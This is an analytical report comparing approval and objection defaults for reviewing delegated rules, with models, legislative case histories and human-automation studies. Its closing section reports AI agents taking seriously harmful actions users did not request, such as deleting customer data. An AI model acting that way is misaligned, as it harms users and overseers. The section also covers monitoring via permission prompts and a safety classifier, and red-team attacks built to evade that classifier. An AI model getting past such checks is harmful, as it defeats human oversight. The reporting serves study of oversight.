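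The two defaults give different results once voting is a burden for the House. A vote takes up time and may anger a lobby, so suppose it is as bad for the House as having the limit one point further from its favourite. The House will then approve a new limit only if it beats the old one by at least a point, so the EPA can get 7 when approval is required. The House will object only if the new limit is worse than the old one by more than a point, so the EPA can get 9 with an objection window. If the burden is two points, the figures are 6 and 10, so the gap is again twice the burden of voting.

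Silence has a similar effect. Suppose voting is free but the House reads only some rules. Under an approval requirement, the EPA gains nothing by asking for more than 8, since the limit will stay at 0 whether the House reads the rule and refuses or never reads it. With an objection window, the EPA can gamble on 10, which will stand if the House doesn't read the rule. If the House does read it, the limit goes back to 0, 10 points from what the EPA wants, while a safe 8 would leave it only 2 points short. If the EPA minds each point equally, it should gamble only when the chance of the House reading the rule is below one in five. Occasional reading can therefore restrain an agency, as long as the agency can't guess which rules the House will read.

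### The cost of a bad fallback

Surprisingly, Romer and Rosenthal found that an approval requirement can leave the people who give approval worse off. The worse they think things will be if they refuse, the more they will accept. In the arsenic example, the House will accept 8 when the old limit is 0, but would accept nothing above 5 if the old limit were 3.

Romer and Rosenthal were mainly interested in school budgets. In Oregon, a school board could raise tax up to a limit without asking voters, but needed a referendum to raise more. The limit was based on a figure from 1916 that grew by 6% a year. In many districts the 1916 figure was low or zero, so voters who rejected the board's budget risked leaving schools with almost no money. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more than otherwise similar districts where the figure was high. They were still preparing a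 test of this when they published.

They also describe a town that votes on replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the highway department can persuade the town to spend. If it is bad enough, a majority will approve a new bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

This is a serious problem for sunset clauses. Romer and Rosenthal warned that bills then before Congress, which would have made programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years, could strengthen the agencies they were supposed to restrain. The same objection applies to the five-year expiry in the House committee's 2025 draft of REINS. Suppose an existing arsenic limit at 3 was about to expire, leaving factories with the old limit of 0. An EPA that wanted 10 could get Congress to accept 8 as a replacement, but only 5 if the existing limit stayed in force after a refusal.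 The argument depends on the agency wanting more regulation than Congress does. An administration that wanted fewer rules could let them expire.

### Counting veto players

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines veto players as people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. An approval requirement lets the House, the Senate and the President each veto a new rule, while an objection window lets each of them veto its removal. Adding reviewers therefore makes a rule harder to adopt under an approval requirement and harder to remove under an objection window.

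According to Tsebelis, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when they need larger majorities. He thinks this stability is good or bad depending on whether one likes the existing policy. The factory's owner and a family living beside the factory may well disagree about that policy.

An extra veto player sometimes makes no difference. With the House at 4 and the President at 10, a Senate at 6 never refuses a change that the other two would accept. Tsebelis would say that the House and the President absorb the Senate. Removing the Senate's right of approval would therefore leave the EPA's limit at 8. If the Senate kept that right and moved to 3, the EPA could get only 6.

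The same idea applies to Britain, where a majority government absorbs the Commons because the MPs who could refuse a rule want nearly what the minister wants. If the minister wants 10 and the majority wants 9, the Commons will accept anything up to 18, so the minister gets 10 under either procedure. A House of Lords that wanted 4 and freely used its powers would hold the minister to 8 under either procedure, because it can annul a negative instrument by itself. The model therefore predicts little difference between the British procedures, apart from the effects of silence and the effort of acting.

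Absent members can also protect a rule. Tsebelis calculates that a motion requiring a majority of all members needs two-thirds of those voting if a quarter are away, and all of them if half are away. He was writing about the European Parliament's amendments, but the same arithmetic applies to its objections to delegated acts. If 180 of its 720 members missed the vote, an objection would need 361 votes from the remaining 540.

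Officials gain freedom when veto players disagree. Once the arsenic limit is between 4 and 10, Congress can't change it, even by an ordinary Act, without making either the House or the President worse off. A disapproval procedure also protects more extreme rules. Suppose the EPA wanted a limit of 15 and issued it. Both houses and the President would agree to an Act that brought the limit back to 10, but a disapproval resolution can only restore 0, and the President prefers 15 to 0.

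Tsebelis cites some evidence that this happens. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank became more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the European Court of Justice became less assertive once governments could pass more European laws without unanimity. Tsebelis calls the evidence preliminary, and neither study is about review of delegated rules.

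Legislators who expect to disagree later can protect themselves by writing a detailed law at the start. Terry Moe argued that, for this reason, agencies have less freedom in divided systems like the American one than in Britain. Tsebelis replied that veto players can write such a law only if they agree on the details. If the House and the President couldn't agree on an arsenic limit, they might pass a vague law and leave the EPA to choose.

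### Inspections and complaints

So far, a reviewer who acts is assumed to know what is in the rule. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes between two ways of finding out, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators look for problems themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, visiting sites and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With fire alarms, legislators set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch agencies for them.

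Patrols take a lot of effort, and much of it goes into rules that nobody minds. Members of Congress also have a reason to leave the work to each other, since they all benefit no matter who does it. Complaints direct their attention to rules that have upset somebody, so a legislature that rarely inspects anything may still have a good deal of control.

An approval requirement resembles a patrol because every rule goes to the reviewer. Objection windows usually depend on complaints, although the Australian Senate's scrutiny committee is more like a patrol.

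Complaints work well when a rule quickly hurts a few people who understand it and have a lobbyist. A factory owner facing a $10 million bill for filters will contact Congress within days. If the EPA instead loosened the arsenic limit, the neighbours might not hear about the change, and any illness could take years to appear, long after a 60-day window for objections had closed. Complaints also work poorly when a rule costs millions of people a little each, because few of them would think it worth their time to object.

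Legislators also have to decide whom to believe. If factory owners object to every new limit, the House learns very little from their objection to this one. A complaint is also useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. With both houses at 4 and the President at 10, the owner could convince majorities in both houses and still lose.

Relying on people to complain is a problem under approval requirements too. If a good rule is stuck in Congress, the people it would protect have to notice that nothing has happened, then persuade both houses to act.

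Scholars disagree about how much control this leaves. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one group who assume that expert officials will mislead legislators and conclude that delegating power means giving it up. Others see how much oversight legislators carry out and assume it is enough. Neither assumption seems safe for delegated rules in general, because the neighbours and the factory owner are in different positions.

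### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the side writing the proposal knows everyone's preferences. Such an agency would never send Congress a rule that Congress would reject. Rejections should therefore come from misjudgements, from gambles that the reviewer won't notice, or from changes in who holds office. This is another reason not to judge a reviewer's power by how many rules it rejects. In the approval example, the House never rejects anything, yet it moves the limit from 10 to 8. An EPA unsure of the House's views might ask for 7 to be safe.

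The model also assumes that all disagreement is along a single dimension. An arsenic rule has a deadline and exemptions as well as a limit, and a majority for a strict limit may include different members from a majority for an early deadline. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a proposer who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. When policy has enough dimensions, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy. If that applied to agencies, an approval requirement might restrain them much less than the example suggests. H.R. 277 would make repeated proposals harder by allowing only one fast-track vote on the same rule in each Congress, though an agency could try a series of different rules.

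The example also treats each rule separately, but legislators make deals that span several issues. The House might accept an arsenic limit of 10 if the President gave it a looser mining rule. Congress could also put the repeal of the arsenic limit into a budget bill that the President badly wanted to sign, which would make his veto much less useful. These deals could help either side, depending on which needed the other more.

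Finally, Congress can influence an agency without stopping its rules. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects agencies, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a waiting period gives members time to question officials and suggest changes informally. With an objection window, the House at 4 can't overturn the arsenic limit alone, but it can hold hearings and threaten the EPA's budget. An EPA that expected a budget fight might set the limit at 9 instead of 10.

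## What happened when a legislature changed the default?

When Congress began requiring its approval for certain proposals that had previously taken effect unless it objected, very few proposals followed. Presidents submitted no plans for reorganising the government under the 1984 approval rule, and Congress appears to have approved only one new rule on evidentiary privilege since 1975. But objection windows have sometimes worked far better than the one in the Congressional Review Act. Congress rejected about a quarter of presidents' reorganisation plans and has blocked nearly two-thirds of its own automatic pay rises. Other things changed along with the default in every case, so the default explains only part of what happened.

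| Subject | Earlier default | Later default | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents' reorganisation plans | Stands unless Congress objects | Needs approval | 1984 |
| Federal rules on evidentiary privilege | Stands unless Congress objects | Needs an Act | 1973 |
| Pay rises for members of Congress | Needs an Act | Takes effect unless Congress blocks it | 1967 and 1975 |
| Costly rules made by Florida agencies | Takes effect without a vote | Needs approval | 2010 |
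| Rulings in trade disputes | Needs every country's agreement | Stands unless every country objects | 1995 |

### Reorganising the government

A reorganisation plan moves offices between departments, merges agencies or creates new ones. President Nixon used one to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. The plan took effect after 60 days because neither house had rejected it, so Congress did not have to pass a law setting up the agency.

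Congress gave presidents this power on and off between 1932 and 1984 and kept changing how it could stop a plan. The table groups the counts from the Congressional Research Service's 2012 guide, *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, by method of objection.

| Law | How Congress could stop a plan | Plans submitted | Plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | A vote of either house | 11 | 11 |
| 1939 and 1945 | A vote of both houses | 12 | 3 |
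| 1949 and its renewals to 1971 | A vote of either house | 93 | 19 |
| 1977 and its renewal in 1980 | A vote of either house, which any member could force | 10 | 0 |
| 1984 | Failure of either house to approve | 0 | 0 |

In all, Congress rejected 33 of 126 plans, or 26%. In 1984 Christopher DeMuth put the number of rejections at 24, but he may have left out President Hoover's 11 orders, which would roughly account for the difference. The table omits 1933 to 1935, when President Roosevelt could reorganise after a waiting period and Congress could stop him only by passing an ordinary law.

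Hoover's orders failed mainly because of their timing. He sent them to Congress in December 1932, a month after losing the election, and the House rejected all 11 in January. Its committee did not want to bind the incoming President, and even Hoover's budget director thought the changes were unwise so close to the inauguration. Without those orders, the rejection rate falls to 19%.

Congress rejected a quarter of plans when both houses had to agree to reject one, and about a fifth under the 1949 law and its renewals, which let either house reject a plan alone. The first figure rests on only three rejections, so the difference means little. Presidents could also see which kind of veto they faced and leave out plans that one house would certainly reject, so the easier veto would not necessarily lead to more rejections.

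In 1977 Congress kept the objection window but made a vote on each plan much more likely. Representative Jack Brooks thought it unconstitutional for plans to become law without a vote, so he added a requirement that committee chairmen introduce a resolution against every plan. If a committee did nothing for 45 days, it lost control of the resolution, and any member could ask for a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority* (2001), President Carter submitted ten plans under these rules, and Congress voted down the resolution against each. Regular votes evidently did not block his plans, though none of the ten involved a major reorganisation.

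Carter also wanted to make a bolder change, turning the Interior Department into a Department of Natural Resources, but he could not get it through. His officials admitted that an ordinary bill for it would fail. A reorganization plan could not create a new department, so they hoped to present the change as renaming an old one. This is good evidence that presidents saw the objection window as a way to get things Congress would not have voted for.

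After the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in Chadha, Congress passed a law confirming all the earlier plans, in case the ruling had undermined them. It also changed the procedure so that a plan needed approval from both houses and the President's signature within 90 days. A plan could not take effect if either house failed to vote on it.

Nobody ever used the new procedure. The power to submit plans lasted about two months, until the end of 1984, which was less than the 90 days Congress allowed itself to consider a single plan. The previous version had lapsed in 1981, and no president had submitted a plan since 1980. Congress had also spent decades narrowing what plans could do. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of the default by comparing Carter's ten plans with the zero submitted in 1984.

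Presidents seemed to want the power even with an approval requirement attached. Reagan asked Congress in 1985 to renew it, and Obama did the same in 2012, planning to merge six trade and business agencies. A guaranteed quick vote without amendments helps a president whose bill might otherwise sit in committee for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) lists several attempts at renewal, none of which became law. A House committee approved the latest in March 2025.

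Congress has reorganised the government by ordinary law in the meantime, most notably when it created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 one senator cited this as proof that Congress could manage without special procedures. An Obama official replied that it had taken a crisis to make Congress act. Both have a point, since Congress can reorganise agencies when it cares enough, but few mergers of trade agencies will ever seem urgent.

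### Privileged conversations

An evidentiary privilege lets someone keep certain information out of court, such as what a client has told a lawyer. In early 1973 the Supreme Court sent Congress a complete set of evidence rules, 13 of which dealt with privilege. The rules would take effect unless Congress intervened.

Critics objected that the draft protected government secrets too broadly, a sensitive issue during Watergate, and that it gave no general protection to conversations between doctors and patients. Congress quickly passed a law saying that none of the evidence rules would take effect until it approved them. When it enacted its own version in 1975, it replaced the 13 privilege rules with a single rule under which federal courts develop privileges case by case. It also required an Act of Congress for any future rule that created, abolished or changed a privilege, a requirement now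 in 28 U.S.C. 2074(b).

Since then, most evidence rules have continued to take effect unless Congress objects, and the Supreme Court has amended them in more than ten different years. Privilege rules need Congress's approval, and that process seems to have produced only one, Rule 502, in 2008.

Rule 502 deals with the accidental disclosure of privileged material. Before it, a company that mistakenly handed over one privileged email among a million documents could, in some courts, lose protection for everything on the same subject, so companies paid lawyers to check every page. In 2006, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked the judges to draft a solution. They did so after public hearings, and Congress enacted it with little opposition. Because Congress had asked for this rule, its approval doesn't show how it would treat an unsolicited privilege rule.

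This comparison is closer than most because the rule-writer and the reviewer are the same under both defaults. But Congress singled out privilege because people disagreed about it, and the drafters might have avoided the subject after 1973 under any default.

The Supreme Court could also make law on privilege by deciding cases. In Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), it held that federal courts must protect what patients tell their psychotherapists, a privilege similar to one in the rejected draft of 1973. The decision did not need approval from Congress, which had told the courts to develop privileges themselves. Counting only rules therefore understates how much the law of privilege changed.

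### Congress's own pay

The default for congressional pay changed in the opposite direction. Until 1967, members of Congress could get a rise only by passing a law, which meant voting for it in public. *Salaries of Members of Congress* (Dwyer, 2004) notes that their pay often went unchanged for long periods, and that later Congresses sometimes reversed unpopular rises.

Congress then set up two ways to avoid that vote. From 1967 a commission recommended salaries every four years, and the President's version of its recommendations could take effect unless Congress disapproved. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal court upheld the scheme's one-house veto in Atkins v. United States, a few years before Chadha. From 1975 members could also receive a yearly rise linked to the pay of other federal employees. Since 1989 a formula based on private-sector wages has set the yearly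 rise, which takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop or reduce it.

Members have stopped a great many of these rises. The Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2025) gives the totals.

| Method | Rises accepted | Rises refused |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 1967–1989 | 3 | 3 |
| Yearly rise, 1975–1989 | 5 | 10 |
| Yearly rise by formula, 1991–2024 | 13 | 21 |

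In total, members of Congress refused 31 of 49 yearly pay rises, or 63%. Since 1989, stopping a rise has been legally as hard as stopping an agency rule under the Congressional Review Act, because both require a law, but it is far easier in practice. Members usually put the pay freeze in a large spending bill and don't vote on it separately. A president who needs that bill won't veto it to protect congressional salaries.

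Voters also understand a pay rise immediately, so letting one take effect without a vote can be riskier for members than voting on it. In February 1987, members of Congress were due a rise of $12,100. The Senate had voted against it, but the House voted 221 to 17 to adjourn until the day after the deadline for blocking it, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Representatives could then vote against the rise when it was too late to stop it.

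House leaders planned to use the same tactic again in 1989, when members were due a 50% rise to $135,000. This time the public was furious. The House voted 238 to 88 against staying away until the deadline had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Both chambers then rejected the rise hours before it would have taken effect, the House by 380 to 48 and the Senate by 94 to 6 (Los Angeles Times, *Pay Hike Killed in Decisive Votes*). The default was the same in both episodes and the leaders' strategy was much the same, so the publicity seems to have made the difference.

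Even then, members could sometimes make it hard for voters to tell how they had acted on pay. In 2003 the House voted 240 to 173 for a procedural rule that barred unrelated amendments to a spending bill, including any that might have blocked the next pay rise. Some called this a vote for the rise. Others answered that members had wanted to add amendments on other subjects, so nobody could know how they would have voted on pay.

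The default doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because members accepted every yearly rise from 2000 to 2006 and refused every one from 2010 to 2024 under the same formula. Their salary has been $174,000 since January 2009, and inflation had cut its value by about 32% by the end of 2024. The system was designed to prevent such long freezes by giving members small, regular rises.

After the uproar of 1989, Congress replaced the commission with a new one, whose recommendations would take effect only if Congress approved them in a recorded vote. The new commission was supposed to convene in 1993, but it has never met. As with reorganisation plans, the proposals stopped after approval replaced objection. But it may well be that nobody would have wanted to recommend another large pay rise in 1993 under either procedure.

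### Florida's ratification law

Florida requires legislative approval for some ordinary agency rules, as the REINS Act would for the federal government. On 17 November 2010, its legislature overrode the governor's veto and made costly rules subject to its approval, which Florida calls ratification (Miller, in *Legislative rule ratification*). Before then, an agency could put such a rule into effect without a vote in the legislature, although a legislative committee examined proposed rules.

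The threshold is $1 million over five years, in either compliance costs or harm to things such as jobs and investment. A rule that cost 1,000 farms slightly more than $200 a year each would exceed it. The REINS Act's main threshold is $100 million in a single year. That is 500 times as high on a yearly basis, though the US economy is far less than 500 times the size of Florida's.

A Florida agency must send a costly rule to the leaders of both houses at least 30 days before the next regular session, and the rule has no effect until the legislature ratifies it, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative oversight of executive agency rulemaking in Florida (2025)* (2025). Because the regular session comes once a year, a rule that just misses the deadline can wait more than a year even if every legislator supports it.

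In early 2026, for example, Florida's environment department needed the legislature to ratify a rule on minimum flows in the Lower Santa Fe and Ichetucknee rivers, including a plan to restore them. The ratification bill was with the Senate's Rules Committee on 3 March, according to WWALS's *WFNF bill in Florida Senate Rules Committee* (2026). The bill's only purpose was to satisfy the condition that had kept the rule from taking effect. Until the rule was ratified, the rivers would not get the protection the department had already decided they needed.

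Supporters of the law say it works smoothly. In *Florida rules throttle has been working since 2010* (2018), the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, quotes Miller's conclusion that ratification had "become routine" and that few rules had needed it. Miller also found that the legislature acted quickly, either ratifying a rule or deciding not to proceed. This is some evidence against the fear that an approval requirement would halt rulemaking.

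It is much weaker evidence that the requirement does any good. Agencies might need few ratifications because few of their rules are expensive, or because they avoid writing expensive ones. An agency that expected a rule to cost $1.1 million could exempt the smallest businesses and bring it down to $950,000. It could also choose assumptions that lower its estimate. Either way, the agency wouldn't send the rule to the legislature, so even a complete list of the rules submitted, ratified and not ratified would miss the cases that matter most. To find those cases, researchers would have to compare early drafts with final rules. Descriptions like Miller's, however favourable, can't substitute for that comparison.

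Legislators have had to adjust the law several times. In 2011 they considered a procedure for withdrawing a rule that the legislature had received on time but not ratified, according to a Florida Senate analysis. Without one, an unratified rule could stay pending indefinitely. A bill that the governor signed in June 2025 apparently requires agencies to withdraw certain rules if the legislature doesn't ratify them in its next session, according to Plural Policy's *SB 108* (2025). The bill's text on the Florida Senate's website also exempts emergency rules from ratification and changes how agencies must estimate costs. The last change suggests that legislators thought some rules were escaping review because agencies had left costs out of their estimates.

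### Rulings in trade disputes

The largest change from approval to objection happened in international trade, but it applied to rulings on whether a country had broken an existing rule. The reviewers include the country that just lost, so the process is more like an agency voting on whether to obey a court than a legislature reviewing an agency's rules.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. If one country complained about another's tariffs or taxes, a panel could investigate and write a report. Under GATT, the report became binding only if the member countries adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it.

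Losing parties did this less often than one might expect. The WTO database lists 136 reports, of which 96, about 70%, were eventually adopted. It lists 41 as unadopted, although the total implies 40. Members considered 28 of these without adopting them and never considered nine others. The unadopted reports listed in the WTO's *Reports* include one on Canadian measures affecting the sale of gold coins and another on US trade measures against Nicaragua.

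Countries probably accepted most defeats because they expected to bring complaints of their own and wanted others to accept those rulings. The veto also affected cases that never reached a report, since a government that expected its opponent to block a ruling might settle for less or not complain at all. The 30% of reports that went unadopted could therefore understate how much the veto protected countries that broke the rules.

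The WTO reversed the default. Any country could previously veto a ruling, but members now adopt each one unless they all agree not to. If Canada won a ruling against the United States, the United States could stop it only if every member, including Canada, agreed to reject it. No ruling is known to have failed this way. Because an objection needs the winner's consent, it gives the loser almost no protection.

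Members also brought disputes more often after the change. The WTO's *GATT disputes* identifies 316 disputes in GATT's 47 years, while members began 295 in the WTO's first eight and a half years. Certainty that a ruling would stand probably encouraged complaints. But the WTO also had more members than GATT did for most of its history, and its agreements covered services and intellectual property. Disputes had also been rising under the old default, from 18 in the late 1970s to 70 in the late 1980s.

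In exchange for losing their veto, countries gained a right of appeal to a new Appellate Body, and members can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. Appointing the Appellate Body's judges still requires consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments for years. The body now has no judges, so a losing country can delay a ruling indefinitely by appealing. Since 11 December 2019, the WTO has been unable to guarantee a binding decision after an appeal, as the European Union complains in its *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

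The United States did this in 2026. On 30 January a panel decided that some US tax credits for clean energy broke trade rules by favouring American products (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). On 24 February the United States blocked new judges for the 95th time, despite a proposal from 130 countries, and appealed the ruling to the same empty body (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains, but others can still block a ruling much as they could under GATT. The default for adopting rulings has never changed back, but one country recovered its veto because the whole system depended on appointing judges, which still needed everyone's approval.

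### Why none of these is a clean experiment

Legislatures usually change a default because something has gone wrong, and whatever went wrong can also affect the results, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the default. Congress took control of privilege rules after a draft had angered it. The commission on pay stopped working after a public outcry that would have deterred anyone from recommending a large rise. In Florida, the legislature that wanted more control over costly rules had just overridden a governor, and that dispute alone may have made agencies more cautious.

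Reorganisation plans also drew far more attention from Congress than most agency rules do, because they averaged a few a year and often affected powerful departments. That probably accounts for much of the gap between the 26% of plans that Congress rejected and the tiny share of agency rules that it has overturned. The rest is probably because plans were easier to block, since one house could stop most of them without the President's agreement.

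Still, the American cases all suggest that an approval requirement has most of its effect before any vote, because rule-writers propose less, wait for an invitation or find another route. In these cases, Congress almost never voted down a proposal submitted under an approval rule. Useful proposals could therefore disappear along with harmful ones without leaving any record.

Florida could provide a better test. Researchers could compare rules estimated to cost slightly less than $1 million with those estimated to cost slightly more, which should otherwise be similar. Agencies make the estimates, so they might push rules below the line, but an unusual number of rules at $950,000 would be evidence that they were avoiding ratification. A legislature could run an even better test by requiring approval for half of its mid-sized rules, chosen at random after agencies had finished writing them,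 and letting the other half stand unless somebody objected. That would show how reviewers treat similar rules under each default, but not how agencies would tailor rules to each one, since they wouldn't know in advance which default would apply.

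## How do people behave when software needs their approval, and when it needs only their silence?

People who have to approve everything a program does soon approve nearly everything. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands that a program asked them to allow, and they did worse later in a session. Reviewers who only have to object have the different problem of working out for themselves when something has gone wrong and whether it is bad enough to stop. Nearly all of this evidence is about single actions, such as deleting a file or changing altitude, so it applies only indirectly to general rules.

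### Consent and exception

Engineers have studied the two defaults since the 1970s. They call the approval default "management by consent" because the machine cannot act until a person agrees. Under the objection default, or "management by exception," the machine acts unless a person steps in.

Managing by exception is older than computers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), quote the management writer Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should see only short summaries, after an assistant had pointed out anything unusually good or bad in them. Engineers later gave the assistant's job to a computer.

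Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put both defaults on a ten-step scale. At step 1 the person does everything, and at step 10 the machine decides everything and ignores the person. The middle steps correspond fairly closely to procedures for delegated rules.

| Step | What the machine does | Closest procedure for delegated rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | UK draft affirmative |
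| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | US major rule |
| 7 | Acts, then has to tell the person | UK made negative, though either House can still annul the rule |

Engineers use the term "management by exception" both for step 6 and for systems that act immediately and leave the person to intervene afterwards. An autopilot that has already begun to climb is harder to correct than one that waits ten seconds first, so it matters which kind an experiment tested.

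### Pilots who approved mistakes

*Automation management strategies*, by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, surveyed 206 airline pilots. Most preferred automation that needs their consent before it acts, and the reason they gave most often was control. They moved towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless they object, when time was short, the workload was high, or the task mattered little. About 78% said automation had surprised them at some point.

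Legislatures try to do something similar when they require approval for important rules and let minor ones stand unless someone objects. But important decisions often have to be made when everyone is busy. Pilots are busiest during departure and arrival, and ministers made the lockdown regulations during a pandemic.

Olson and Sarter (2001) then tested whether consent gave pilots the control they wanted. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, they asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic controllers sent the pilots instructions, and the aircraft's computers proposed ways to carry them out. Each descent contained a different problem. In some, the instruction's goals could not all be met, and in others the computers were going to carry out a sound instruction wrongly.

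In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots often missed problems and let the computers go ahead, especially when short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing when the computers would carry out an instruction wrongly, and worst when the computers did more than the pilots expected. The researchers blamed poor feedback from the computers and the difficulty of predicting what the computers would do next.

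Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that when a pilot enters a new runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the pilot to keep to those limits. Pilots tend to check that the change they asked for has happened and don't look for changes they didn't ask for. Members of a chamber reviewing the taxi fee could likewise check that the fee was £120 and overlook a clause that abolished the discount for electric cabs.

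Software that makes approval easier can also make mistakes harder to spot. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded the controller's instructions into the aircraft's computers automatically, so pilots didn't have to enter them. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice when a controller told them to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some assumed the autopilot had broken and tried to fix it. Typing in the altitude had apparently helped pilots remember how high they were.

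In another simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. An agency could likewise satisfy every duty to inform Congress with a document in which few members would find the figure that mattered.

The experiment with 30 pilots did not include management by exception, so it can't show that consent is the worse default. The pilots might have missed even more if the computers had acted without asking. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two defaults directly in 2002. Their 12 participants each controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets, using manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for others, and nobody told them which group they were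 in.

Consent had some clear advantages in performance over both alternatives. How hard people felt they were working and how much they trusted the computer also depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice, as well as on the default. This is the best experimental support for requiring approval, but the study was small and nobody supervised more than four drones. A reviewer with four drones can probably consider each request properly, but it is much less clear that a reviewer could do so with 400 requests a day, which a group of AI agents might easily produce.

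### When to object

The hard part of management by exception is deciding when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this for a proposed air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only if something went wrong. They brought together four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot, gave them the rules of the future system, and showed them a radar picture with two crossing streams of traffic. In the scenario, one aircraft then lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its pilot had said it was climbing.

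One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately and keep them five miles apart. Others replied that this would cause "a mad scramble" and that the aircraft might not need so much space. Someone suggested leaving the pilots in charge but making them announce every move, which another controller thought would swamp him with messages. They considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but nobody knew what the ones behind would do. A warning was not much use when they couldn't say where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

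Dekker and Woods describe a double bind that air traffic controllers face in deciding when to step in. A controller who steps in early has little evidence and has to restrict many aircraft, most of which would have been fine. If the controller waits for better evidence, there may be no time left to use it. Supervisors in steel plants had the same problem in the 1970s, when the plants first automated their processes. They could not tell whether the machinery was already correcting a fault, and they often didn't intervene as the fault got worse.

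The study had only six participants, used a static picture and set no time limit. It also did not test how the same people would have managed under consent. But the unlimited time probably made the problem easier than it would be in practice, and the participants still could not agree.

Reviewers of delegated rules avoid part of the double bind because the objection window's known end date keeps them from putting off the decision forever. But they may have to decide before there is any evidence, as with the loosened arsenic limit.

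Dekker and Woods doubt that an automatic alarm would help much, because somebody has to choose the level at which it goes off. If the level is too low, the alarm will often sound when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, the controller will have to take over in the middle of an emergency. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that a person could ask questions before it fails.

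They also doubt that controllers would improve much with practice. After a near miss, a controller is likely to intervene earlier the next time. But a controller who intervenes early can't find out whether it was necessary, and so may gradually go back to intervening late, until there is another near miss. Legislators who stop a rule have the same problem, since they never see how it would have worked.

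### Permission prompts

AI agents have given researchers far more data on approval than pilots did. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked for the user's approval before each action, such as running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

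That figure doesn't prove anyone was careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 97% of them. To find out whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic had to know which ones were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate AI program that blocks risky actions.

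| Result for the 1,053 dangerous commands | Number |
|---|---|
| The tester and the classifier both stopped it | 137 |
| Only the classifier stopped it | 800 |
| Only the tester stopped it | 6 |
| Neither stopped it | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, which suggests that a tired human reviewer adds almost nothing to a decent automatic one.

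Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, but part of it may be that the people who got through 50 requests were those who clicked fastest from the start.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial setting, so they had little to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results while announcing that the classifier would replace most of these requests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

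The commands also had a right answer, since nobody sensible would have allowed them. A £120 taxi fee is not dangerous as those commands were, and two careful reviewers could read every page and still disagree about it. The experiment measures whether people notice an obvious error, which is a necessary but fairly small part of reviewing a rule.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved each action, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data that customers relied on. The figure was 2.4% when the classifier screened the actions instead. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because another AI model judged the harm and users chose their own settings, so people doing riskier work may well have preferred to approve each step.

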